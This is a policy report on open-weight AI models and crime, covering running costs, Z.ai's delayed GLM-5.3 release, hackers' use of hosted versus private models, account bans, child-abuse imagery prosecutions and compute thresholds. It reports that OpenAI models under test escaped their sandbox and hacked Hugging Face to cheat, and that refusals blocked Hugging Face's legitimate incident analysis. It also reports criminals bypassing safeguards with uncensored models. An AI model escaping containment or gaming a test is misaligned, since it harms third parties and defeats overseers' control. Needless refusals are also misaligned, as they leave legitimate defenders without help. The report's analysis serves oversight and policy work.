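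Like GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 is a strong Chinese model. The open-weight developer Moonshot AI launched it in July, and Uren noted that it came second and third on two general indexes, though Moonshot said it still trailed the best closed models. AISI planned to run the same hacking tests on it once the weights were out. In October its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the general index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, but about 20 points below it on a test of scientific work, according to Lambert. The users whose opinions Lambert collected disagreed about how good the model was.

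### What it costs to run a large model privately

Anyone can download these models for free, but far fewer people can afford the hardware to run them. In April, after the announcement of Mythos Preview, Lambert argued in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that critics of open-weight models were forgetting this. He listed three things that somebody would need to reproduce Mythos's abilities: the weights, the software tools that let the model act on other computers, and enough chips to run it. He guessed that Mythos had about 8 trillion weights and would need about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at around $10,000 a day.

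A rough calculation shows how the cost depends on size. A chip has to keep the weights in its own fast memory, so

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*. Stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, they take up 744 GB. CAISI ran the model in this form because Z.ai seems to serve it to customers that way. An H200 chip, one of the types that CAISI used, has 141 GB of memory, so the parameters alone need six of them. The chips also need room for the text that the model is working on. A standard server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB, which leaves 384 GB for this.

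Lambert's estimate works out to about $100 per chip per day, or just over $4 an hour. At that rate, an eight-chip server costs about $800 a day to rent, or $290,000 a year. H200s may cost a little more than the H100s he had in mind. Buying the server would cost several hundred thousand dollars, plus electricity and someone to maintain it. Storing the weights at 4 bits each would halve the memory needed, usually with some loss of quality, so four chips could be enough.

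Most teenagers could not afford to keep such a server permanently, but a successful ransomware gang, a medium-sized company or a rich individual could. It also costs a tiny fraction of what it costs to train such a model. People who only need the server occasionally can rent it by the hour. The 12 to 48 hours that GLM-5.3 took to break into Firefox would cost between $400 and $1,600 on one server, which roughly agrees with Epoch's figure of $1,000.

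For many purposes, running a model on a private server still costs more than using a hosted one. A long run on the hosted GLM-5.2 costs $46, so a user would need about 17 such runs a day before a server at $800 a day became cheaper, if the server could handle that many. Someone who chooses the private server for less work is paying extra for privacy or control. TeamT5's impression that Kimi K3 was too expensive for Chinese hackers to run suggests that price limits even state-affiliated groups.

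Lambert's argument about chips has nevertheless weakened since April. He was estimating the cost of an 8-trillion-parameter model, ten times the size of GLM-5.2. But GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits and appears to be much smaller. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives its size as 320 billion parameters, which at 8 bits each would take 320 GB and fit on three H200s, or four to leave working room. Even if it is as large as GLM-5.2, it needs one server rather than a dozen. His argument about tools still holds to some extent, but attackers can download tools too, as the people behind the July attack on Taiwan apparently did.

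### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. It said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would first spend two weeks testing and strengthening the safeguards. Meanwhile, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying an open release.

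No American law required this. California's SB 53 would have required little of Z.ai even if the state could enforce it against a company in Beijing, because the law's heavier duties and civil penalty apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million. That revenue has doubled every year since 2022, and at that rate it could still be under the limit in 2027. The threshold is meant to spare small companies, but it also exempts Z.ai from the heavier duties and the penalty, though investors valued the company at $65 billion in July 2026 and its model rivals the best closed models at writing exploits.

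Z.ai had other reasons to be careful. Its shares trade in Hong Kong, it was planning a second listing in Shanghai, and it wants customers abroad. Both Washington and Beijing were considering limits on Chinese open-weight models that summer, and a developer that ignored the danger might have hastened them. A delay can also be good for business. Brand pointed out that developers increasingly wait a few weeks before publishing a new model's weights, which makes them its only supplier in the meantime. Moonshot withheld the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro for about two weeks in October and promised to publish them by 4 November.

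Z.ai briefly restrained itself even though American law didn't bind it, which suggests that Chinese developers won't always publish a model the moment it is ready. But it then released the weights, and that can't be undone. The MIT licence lets people use, change and redistribute them almost without conditions, and Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control what people did with them. Some of its protections, such as screening risky requests and monitoring the model's work, operate only if whoever hosts the model chooses to run them. The refusals built into the model itself were easy to get past, if Anthropic's tests are right.

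The European Commission could order Z.ai to withdraw the model from the EU market, and Z.ai could respond by taking down its own download page. But the copies people had already made would remain.

### Whether the harm has arrived

On 6 October, more than a month after the weights of GLM-5.3 became public, Lambert wrote that there was little public evidence of much change. He thought the predicted disaster hadn't happened, and Blanco reported that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert also argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April. He expected that a leak would have led to more attacks, but by accelerating existing trends rather than causing a sudden jump. He wrote that people who had predicted disaster from such a leak would probably be proved wrong.

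Later that month, a rush of announcements revealed critical flaws in widely used software, and people called the episode "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), Lambert still largely agreed with his earlier post but was "nervous about it". He conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period in which the whole software industry would have to change how it works. He also gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted instability rather than catastrophe. So far, he wrote, the trouble had mostly affected organisations that run large digital products, and public infrastructure had kept working.

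Lambert's best argument is that a flaw is only one part of an attack. In Epoch's Firefox experiment, the attacker would still have had to set up a malicious website, get victims to visit it before they installed Mozilla's fix, and then profit from the stolen files. People who fear open-weight models often treat the ability to write exploits as if it were enough to carry out the whole crime.

The lack of attributed attacks is weaker evidence. A provider may have logs of criminals misusing its hosted model and may publish a report, but no provider has logs if they run their own copy, and the victim sees only the attack. Dream had the attackers' own files from the Taiwan operation and still couldn't tell which model they had used. Serious attacks with GLM-5.3 could therefore have happened without anybody linking them to it, though it is just as possible that there weren't any. A month is also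 a short time for attacks to happen and be discovered, since a criminal group has to learn to use a new tool and its victims may take months to notice.

Saxe, who writes about AI and cybersecurity, had argued nearly the opposite of Lambert in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He argues that criminals gain more from a fairly good model they can run privately than from an excellent one with restricted access. He thinks most criminal operations aren't held up by one difficult task, so they would benefit from agents that help with many ordinary ones. If he is right, tests of the hardest exploits measure the wrong thing, and Lambert was looking for a dramatic event when an increase in familiar crimes is more likely.

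### What defenders gain

The best-documented use of an open-weight model in a serious security incident was by the victim, Hugging Face, a company that hosts many of the world's open-weight models. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of some of its models with their safeguards off. The models broke out of the test environment and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Uren blames a "sloppy testing sandbox". OpenAI was subject to every rule that Californian law imposes on large developers, and the attack itself involved no open-weight model.

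Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with hosted models from the leading American companies. This meant sending them real attack commands and malicious code, and their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a victim's requests from an attacker's. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, so none of its sensitive data had to leave the company. The model processed a log of more than 17,000 recorded actions, reconstructed the order of events and identified which passwords and keys the intruders had touched. Hugging Face said that this took hours when it would usually take days.

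Providers can reduce this problem by checking who their customers are. OpenAI and Anthropic both let organisations register for access to their best models for security work. But a company under attack may not have registered, and one in a country the provider doesn't serve can't register.

AISI lists other benefits of open-weight models. Users can adapt them to specific tasks and pay only for the computing. Some kinds of safety research require access to the weights. Nobody can alter or discontinue a model while people depend on it. When Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, a German hospital running an open-weight model on its own server would have been unaffected. Being impossible to recall makes a dangerous model harder to control, but it also protects honest users from decisions by a supplier or another country's government.

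Z.ai emphasises these advantages. By its own count, its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. It also offers to scan open-source projects for bugs at their maintainers' request. Finding a flaw helps defenders only once somebody has fixed it and users have installed the fix. Anthropic, which has reason to play down these advantages, agrees that GLM-5.3's abilities can help people secure their systems.

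Uren therefore thinks the United States shouldn't ban foreign open-weight models outright, although he expects both the US and Chinese governments to restrict new ones. Lambert opposes a national ban because he thinks development would simply move to another country. A ban on using models already in circulation would be worse still. Hugging Face would have obeyed it and lost the tool it used to investigate the break-in, while a criminal with the same weights could have kept using them.

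## Which AI models criminals use and who can cut them off

Criminals can run a model such as GLM-5.3 on their own servers, where no AI company can stop them. The best evidence on how many do so comes from three companies that investigate hacking. Cisco's security team, Talos, recovered logs from hackers' machines, while Google and Anthropic can watch how people use the models they host. Most of the offenders whom Talos and Anthropic describe used hosted models, but both companies' methods would produce this result even if many other criminals ran their own models.

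### Logs from hackers' machines

Programming tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex save a record of the user's requests on the user's computer. Some hackers accidentally exposed these records online, and Talos collected them. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, describes a "significant corpus" of them. Some hackers used the models to write malicious software, some to run larger criminal campaigns, and many to look for flaws in other people's software. The main findings describe patterns and don't count offenders.

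Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers mostly used closed models. Some seemed to be using hacked companies' accounts, which saved them the cost of computing. One French-speaking hacker, probably a modestly skilled programmer, used an AI tool to turn public information about a known flaw into an automated system for stealing passwords. The system scanned 9,180 machines and took passwords or source code from 54.

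Talos found that safeguards "did not provide much protection" on any of the models or platforms. One novice used a model to build software for knocking websites offline and eventually controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the model objected only after it had written the basic program. When a model refused another hacker's request, the hacker switched to an uncensored model (one without trained refusals) and used it to finish the work.

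Biasini told Axios that he had hoped for more protection. He also thought the models were difficult to restrict, because many people look for software flaws as a legitimate job. Stricter safeguards would block more criminals, but also more of these people. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* calls this a "safety penalty" and cites the safeguards that hindered Hugging Face's investigation of a break-in to its own systems.

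Unlike a provider's own figures, these logs cover several companies' models and can include misuse that the provider never noticed. But they come from people careless enough to expose them, and from tools that mostly connect to hosted models. A hacker who used only a downloaded model, with other software, was unlikely to appear in the collection. The man who switched to an uncensored model appears because he had started with an ordinary one.

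### What Google and Anthropic can see

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) explained in May that the company's threat reports combine what it sees on Gemini with its own research and the work of Mandiant, a Google subsidiary that investigates break-ins for other companies. Google can therefore find out about attacks that never involved Gemini.

Google's next report, published on 8 September, describes a criminal group that used a team of AI agents to steal thousands of passwords and keys in less than six hours, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). Google also suspected a China-linked group of breaking into other organisations' cloud computers and running an open-weight model there. If so, the group avoided both monitoring by an AI provider and the cost of the hardware.

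In November Google reported that attacks driven by AI agents had crossed a "significant threshold". Mancini (2026), in *Google*, describes attackers whose systems continuously study software updates, work out which flaw each one fixes and build an attack on it, without human involvement. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said the attacks exploited known weaknesses that had not been fixed, but did so faster and on a larger scale. He had said in September that one could assume all hackers now used AI in some way. That is an experienced analyst's judgement, and we can't tell from Google's cases what share of hackers run their own models.

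Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The users of 560 of these accounts (67.3%) had used Claude to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 54 had used it to move deeper into a network they had already entered. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

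All 832 accounts used a hosted model, because Anthropic can ban only its own users. Anthropic found them through automated checks and its own investigations, then left out accounts it knew too little about. The proportion of risky accounts rose over the year. This could be because hackers became more dangerous, because Anthropic got better at catching serious offenders, or because it kept fuller records on them.

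Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud and surveillance. Anthropic chose them as its most notable cases and says they aren't typical. Its safeguards had mixed results. In one Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but was less consistent with the rest of the work.

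The safeguards did almost nothing to stop a fraud involving more than 20 dating apps. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play over 4,700 invented people, who chatted with at least 25,000 real users in two weeks. Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and nothing in it revealed that the studio was charging users who thought they were talking to humans.

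### Why the records overstate hosted models

The size of the bias depends on how much easier it is to catch one group than the other:

hosted share of known cases = (H × h) ÷ (H × h + S × s)

H is the number of criminals using hosted models, S is the number running their own, and the small letters are the chances that a criminal in each group is discovered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group has 500 criminals and that investigators discover 20% of the first group but only 1% of the second. They would know of 100 criminals using hosted models and five running their own, so hosted models would account for 95% of known cases but only half of actual cases.

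A change in the number of people caught could also be misleading. If 400 of the 500 hosted users bought their own servers, the providers would catch 20 people instead of 100. That drop might look like a success for the providers' safeguards.

Models that criminals run themselves leave traces, though not with an AI company. Police can find them on a seized computer, and a cloud company or its customer may notice somebody else's model running on their machines. Attackers also make mistakes, as with the files from the July attack on Taiwan. Cimpanu (2026) reports another case in *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs*, in which the security firm CloudSEK got into a hacker's infrastructure and recovered a log of more than 1.9 million lines. The campaign had collected over 50,000 passwords, keys and other secrets in ten days.

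CloudSEK identified six AI tools in that campaign, each used for a different task. Banning the hacker from one of them would have interrupted part of the operation, but the hacker might have found a replacement. The campaign also shows that one operation can use both hosted models and the criminal's own, so sorting criminals into users of one or the other can be misleading.

### What account bans achieve

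A ban works best against somebody who has one account and no easy alternative. Many of the criminals in Anthropic's September report were not limited in this way. They used stolen API keys, which are codes that let a company's software use a hosted model, with the usage billed to the company. Their requests appear to the provider to come from a paying customer. Either the provider or the customer can block the key, but one of them has to notice the theft first.

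Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless paid, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A lone hacker with political motives ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. He targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties and media, and got into at least 14. Anthropic disrupted both operations, but too late for many of the victims. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* noted the same weakness at Google in 2025. Google disabled accounts after detecting misuse, which left hackers time to get something useful first.

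Determined users also return after being banned. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a platform that gave life scientists access to Claude in countries where the company doesn't offer it, but the operator regained access within days. The operator also had a system that sent requests to a competitor's more permissive model when Claude might refuse them. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to a second set of accounts. A criminal reseller could do the same, though neither of these cases is ordinary crime.

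Banning a customer can be useless against software that no longer depends on the provider's models. One customer, probably a consultant in Mali, used Claude to help build a phone surveillance system for the country's intelligence service. The finished system runs on local models. Anthropic banned the customer, which disrupted further design work, but acknowledged that the ban did not affect the system already in use.

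Successful cutoffs tend to come early, before the criminal has a finished product or an audience. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency that seemed to sell political influence. The network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but Anthropic found little sign of real readers when it removed the account. Anthropic can't prove that the sites would have become popular otherwise, but the network lost a cheap way to write articles, and social media companies had not yet had to deal with a successful campaign.

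Cooperation between providers also helps. The dating app studio used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for images and short replies. Anthropic shared its findings with those companies so that each could act against the part of the fraud that used its models. This would not have worked if the studio had been running the other models itself.

### Why criminals still use hosted models

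Criminals had practical reasons to prefer ordinary commercial models in 2025. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* explained that uncensored models needed hardware many criminals lacked, and that models sold on criminal markets were often scams. Sellers sometimes had no model of their own. In February 2026 Google reported that Xanthorox, a criminal service advertised as an independent model, relied on commercial hosted models whose safeguards its operators had bypassed. Those models' providers could therefore cut off Xanthorox's customers, even if the customers did not know whose models they were using.

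Hardware has since become less of an obstacle, because one rented server can now run a strong open-weight model. But a criminal with a stolen key needs no server, gets somebody else's technical support, and leaves a trail that leads first to the key's owner. Hosted models will probably remain attractive to criminals as long as stolen access is cheap and the safeguards are easy to get past.

That makes the Talos finding about weak safeguards less serious than it sounds. If hosted models blocked every malicious request, more criminals would have a reason to switch to an uncensored model, as the hacker in the logs did. They would lose some convenience and perhaps some capability, but the providers could no longer monitor them. One documented switch doesn't show how many others would switch or how many would give up.

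There is better evidence that providers can keep criminals away from their best models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos in the cases it investigated. A Russian-speaking extortionist attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to gain access to an unreleased Claude model. He tried more than a dozen routes, and all of them failed. Anthropic is reporting on its own defences, and it can't count misuse it hasn't detected. Even so, an account restricted to vetted customers is much harder to obtain than an ordinary one, although the benefit lasts only until a comparable open-weight model comes out.

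Company rules do reach many criminals, though often late, and sometimes they only push them elsewhere. Companies mostly enforce these rules by choice. California's SB 53, for example, concerns catastrophic risks and doesn't require Anthropic to close the account of someone who runs romance scams on dating apps.

### AI-made images of child abuse

Hackers can keep their AI use secret even when their attack becomes public. People who use AI to make sexual images of children have a harder time avoiding detection if they share the images, because the images themselves are illegal. Once an offender posts or sells them, investigators can find evidence of a crime, whichever model he used.

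The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, searches for child sexual abuse images and takes reports from the public. For *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023), its analysts examined one dark web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. They assessed the 11,108 most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. The report warned that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then produce unlimited images offline, where no one could detect them.

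The IWF found 13 AI-made videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025, about two thirds of them in the most serious category under British law. These figures don't show how many people make such material, since one offender can produce thousands of images, and they leave out whatever offenders keep to themselves. But better searching is unlikely to explain such a large rise.

Hosted models are part of this problem too. In January 2026 the IWF found sexualised images of girls aged 11 to 13 that forum users said they had made with Grok, xAI's model. The British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X, the social network that offers Grok, over sexualised images of adults and children. X restricted Grok's image editing within days. Regulators could pressure X because it has a business in Britain and controls the service.

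When an offender uses a downloaded model instead, the police can still arrest him. US prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg of Wisconsin in May 2024, alleging that he had made more than 13,000 images with Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download. Investigators learned about him because Instagram reported his account for distributing such images, some of which he had allegedly sent to a 15-year-old boy.

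In Britain, Hugh Nelson took orders for abuse images and used 3D software with AI features to make them from ordinary photographs of real children. He offered his services to an undercover police officer. In October 2024 a court in Bolton sentenced him to 18 years in prison for making the images and for other offences, including encouraging others to rape children.

A larger operation began with a Danish man who sold access to AI-generated images on his website. Danish police arrested him in November 2024. By the end of February 2025, police forces working with Europol, the EU's police agency, had identified 273 suspects and arrested 25 people across 19 countries. The arrests show that even users of a private model can be exposed through their customers, payments and messages. Europol said the lack of national laws on such images had made the investigation exceptionally difficult.

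Some countries did not need a new law. Britain has banned "pseudo-photographs" of child abuse, images that merely look like photographs, since the 1990s. American law is less straightforward. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed the charge against Anderegg for possessing obscene images at home, citing a constitutional right to private possession that doesn't extend to images of real children. The judge allowed the production and distribution charges to proceed.

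Governments can also make the tool illegal for the person who uses it. The British government announced plans in February 2025 to criminalise possessing, creating or distributing AI tools designed to generate abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Such a law applies to a man with a modified model on his laptop as well as to a company. It gives police grounds to charge him for having the tool even if he hasn't made any images, though it doesn't help them find the laptop.

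### Arrests and convictions

Most criminal law applies regardless of the tool the offender used, so the fraudster in Lyon is already breaking French law. A country with no AI statute can still imprison people who commit crimes with AI. A duty on developers can make those crimes harder to commit or easier to detect.

In October 2024, a Tokyo court convicted Ryuki Hayashi, a man with no background in computing, of creating malware with the help of several generative AI services, and gave him a three-year suspended sentence. The same month, Hong Kong police arrested 27 people over a romance scam that used AI to change the scammers' faces on video calls. The police said victims had lost about $46 million.

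Local police could reach the suspects in these cases. Cooperation between countries can also bring suspects abroad to trial. Morocco extradited Sébastien Raoult, a French member of ShinyHunters, to the United States, where a judge sentenced him to three years in prison in January 2024. His crimes didn't depend on AI. His imprisonment didn't end the group's activity, since Anthropic was disrupting other suspected affiliates two years later.

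Nobody can calculate a conviction rate for AI-assisted crime, because police forces and courts rarely record whether an offender used AI. For cybercrime in general, Third Way, an American think tank, estimated in 2018 that the authorities made an arrest in about three of every 1,000 reported incidents. The estimate is rough and old, but hackers who face a risk of arrest anywhere near that low might not fear even a long sentence. If AI lets one person attack hundreds of organisations, the number of incidents could grow much faster than the number of investigators.

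Criminal liability is harder to assign when a model contributes to a crime without anyone intending it to. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, starts from the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021 to kill the Queen. A chatbot on the app Replika had encouraged him. Krook thinks a human who had said the same things would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The law doesn't treat the chatbot as a person with intentions, so it couldn't be guilty of anything. Chail was easy to convict and received a nine-year sentence.

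In Krook's harder example, a user gives an AI agent a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime to achieve it. The user didn't want the crime, the developer may not have foreseen it, and the agent can't stand trial, which may leave no one liable. Krook would make users liable for commonly known risks even without intent, and would make it an offence to knowingly bypass a model's safeguards. Developers would be liable for harm to the public and for systemic risks.

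The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was close to that example, except that OpenAI was both the user and the developer. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident, Mancini reports, accusing it of disregarding public safety and failing to be transparent. Mancini mentions one statute that Bonta accused OpenAI of breaking, the state's Unfair Competition Law, which is decades older than SB 53.

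## What a rich individual or private group can train alone

Most of the criminals and hackers in the public record used models that companies had trained. Someone with enough money could instead train their own, without a developer teaching it to refuse requests or a provider able to close their account. Fine-tuning a downloaded model can cost a few hundred dollars, while training a new model of the size that AI laws cover costs tens or hundreds of millions. Keeping up with the leading companies costs billions a year.

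### Fine-tuning a downloaded model

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token for each weight that the model uses to process the token. Many large models use only some of their weights at a time. Suppose a downloaded model uses 40 billion, and its new owner fine-tunes it on a billion tokens, roughly the text of 8,000 novels. The training compute is

6 × 40 billion × 1 billion = 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP

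An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so the job takes about 170 chip-hours. Customers were paying about $2.74 an hour for an H100 in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, the job would cost under $500. Fine-tuning a very large model is often inefficient, but even if the chips ran at a tenth of the speed assumed here, the job would cost less than $5,000.

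A more ambitious project can still be cheap. DeepSeek reported a computing cost of $294,000 for turning its V3 model into R1, which was much better at mathematics and programming.

Fine-tuning works best when the model already has the abilities its owner wants. It can remove refusals or add some specialist skill, but a hobbyist with $5,000 can't use it to make a downloaded model rival the best closed ones.

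### Training a new model

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the cost of a training run as

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations it could do each second if it never had to wait. For an H100, this is 9.89 × 10^14. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into useful training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so 40% is a good result. At 40% utilisation, an H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the figure used above.

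At that speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, takes about 7 million chip-hours. That would cost $14 million at $2 an hour, a common assumption in older estimates, or $19 million at the October price. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for most training, because the Chinese developers they study used H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections. A private group with little experience might not achieve higher utilisation.

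| Utilisation | Chip-hours for 10^25 FLOP | Cost of 10^25 FLOP at $2.74 an hour | Cost of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7.0 million | $19 million | $190 million |
| 35% | 8.0 million | $22 million | $220 million |
| 15% | 18.7 million | $51 million | $510 million |

Somebody who paid the median advertised price, $3.53 an hour, would pay almost 30% more. Newer chips may lower the cost. Nvidia's B200 has about 2.3 times the peak speed of an H100, so at the same utilisation, training on it costs less if it rents for less than about $6.20 an hour. Storing numbers less precisely also lowers the cost. Denain and Wu say the 8-bit format that MiniMax used for one model raises peak speed by about 50%. That would cut the cost by a third.

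These figures cover only the computing for one successful run. They leave out failed runs, experiments, data and staff, which together usually cost far more. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that only 9.6% of it went into the final training of released models. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax, which spent $141 million over a year, and 12.3% at Z.ai, which spent $216 million over a year. If a private developer's share fell within this range, a developer whose final run cost $22 million would spend between $100 million and $230 million on computing in total.

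A developer behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because it can copy what has worked for others. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

Staff are the other large expense, accounting for 29% to 49% of development costs in Epoch AI's 2024 study of earlier frontier models. Including staff at that share would bring the private developer's total to roughly $140 million to $450 million, which a billionaire could afford but somebody who is merely well off could not.

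At least one private group has already owned enough chips to train a model with 10^25 FLOP. In 2021 High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund co-founded by Liang Wenfeng, spent about 1 billion yuan (roughly $150 million) on a computing cluster with about 10,000 Nvidia A100s, an older type of chip. At 40% utilisation, the cluster could have finished such a run in about three months. High-Flyer built it mainly for trading and research, and Liang later used the fund's money to start DeepSeek. He didn't need outside investors or customers to get close to the frontier, and the world learned how close he was because DeepSeek published its models.

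### Matching the frontier

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that the cost of the most expensive training runs has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a margin of error from 2.0 to 3.1. At that rate, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's data in *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive run up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. These estimates include the cost of chips only for the part of their working life that each run uses up, but a developer that buys its chips has to pay the full price.

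AI companies spend much more in total than any one training run costs. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Some of that spending goes to serving customers, which a private owner wouldn't need to do. But a data centre that draws one gigawatt costs $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Only a few dozen people have fortunes that large, and they hold most of that wealth in shares they couldn't sell quickly without lowering the price.

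Elon Musk is the clearest example of a very rich man who set out to match the leading AI developers, and he didn't do it alone. His company xAI raised billions from investors, hired well-known researchers and sold access to its model, Grok. By the time xAI could compete with those developers, it had offices and customers and was subject to regulators like any other large company, and the UK regulator Ofcom could investigate X over Grok's images.

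### What the thresholds miss

A rich individual is more likely to stay behind the frontier, where compute thresholds work less well. Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk, though its provider can argue otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it has similar abilities. But the Commission would have to know about the model, and a purely private one seems to fall outside the Act.

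California's SB 53 has a different gap. To spare start-ups, the legislature made the law's heavier duties and civil penalty also depend on annual revenue above $500 million. Suppose an heiress spent $300 million of her inheritance on training a model above the compute threshold. She would have only the lighter duties and face no civil penalty, because an inheritance isn't revenue. An industrialist would be more likely to exceed the limit, because the law also counts the revenue of companies under the same control.

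Fine-tuning hardly affects the compute totals. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a person who modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that is about 14,000 times the compute in the $500 example. SB 53 counts a developer's later fine-tuning toward a model's total compute, which stops a company from splitting one large project into two smaller ones. But $500 of extra training makes no practical difference to a total that size.

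Better training methods also let developers reach the same performance with less compute. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that continued, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP would need less than 10^25 a little over two years later, which is below both the Californian and the European thresholds. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, competed with the leading American models of its day after about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training, a third of the European threshold. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million.

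The compute that a model uses while answering doesn't count either. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which improved greatly at mathematics and programming by reasoning at length before it replied. A much smaller version, o1-mini, was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP but still beat many frontier models at programming. They also ask whether dozens or hundreds of small models working together are less dangerous than one large model.

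A fixed compute threshold can miss dangerous developers while burdening harmless ones. How to count the compute is open to dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include compute from failed runs, or from generating artificial training data with another model. A developer close to the threshold could choose the answers that kept it below. Cheaper chips will also push a growing number of ordinary models above the threshold. Epoch AI projects that tens to hundreds of models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030.

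A billionaire planning a crime, though, would have little reason to spend $140 million training a large model from scratch, which is what the thresholds measure. GLM-5.3 is free and already very good at hacking, so the money would be better spent on servers and skilled people.

### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover a developer as a whole once it spends $1 billion a year on AI research. They compare AI companies to banks. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a safe financial product can become risky overnight if the bank's internal processes fail. They think the safety of a widely used AI system similarly depends on what its developer continues to do.

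This approach could cover dangers that aren't features of any one model, such as a stolen training method, a saboteur on the staff, or a powerful model that the company uses only to trade on financial markets. It would also avoid arguments about when an updated model counts as a new one, because a developer could report regularly on everything it was training, storing or running. A company might try to avoid the rules by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that bankruptcy, labour and banking law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that such a split would be obvious in an industry with so few large developers.

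The proposal would not cover the heiress with $300 million. It probably would not have covered Z.ai in the year to mid-2025 either, when the company spent $216 million on computing for research and development. A $100 million threshold would cover more of these developers, but also many ordinary companies, and Ball and Ramakrishnan want to concentrate the government's scarce expertise on the frontier.

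They acknowledge this gap, writing that if models well behind the frontier could help many people build biological weapons, regulating the largest developers would still be necessary but might not be adequate. They say of the remaining risk that "we do not have any very good answer." Strict limits on possessing and using powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close international cooperation. They have more confidence in large investments to protect critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models for defence. They wrote this in July 2025, before anyone could download a model that came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits. People now can, so the problem they left open has begun to appear, at least for hacking.

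### Moving offshore

A developer who does fall under a law could try to move abroad. In *Offshore*, an essay for the legal publication Lawfare, Nussbaum (2023) expects AI companies to exploit differences between countries' laws, as rich people do with tax havens. He imagines a firm that wants to sell election misinformation. A holding company in Bermuda licenses a model from Ireland, trains it on data from a country with weak privacy law, rents a data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to Guernsey. Each country's authorities see only part of the business.

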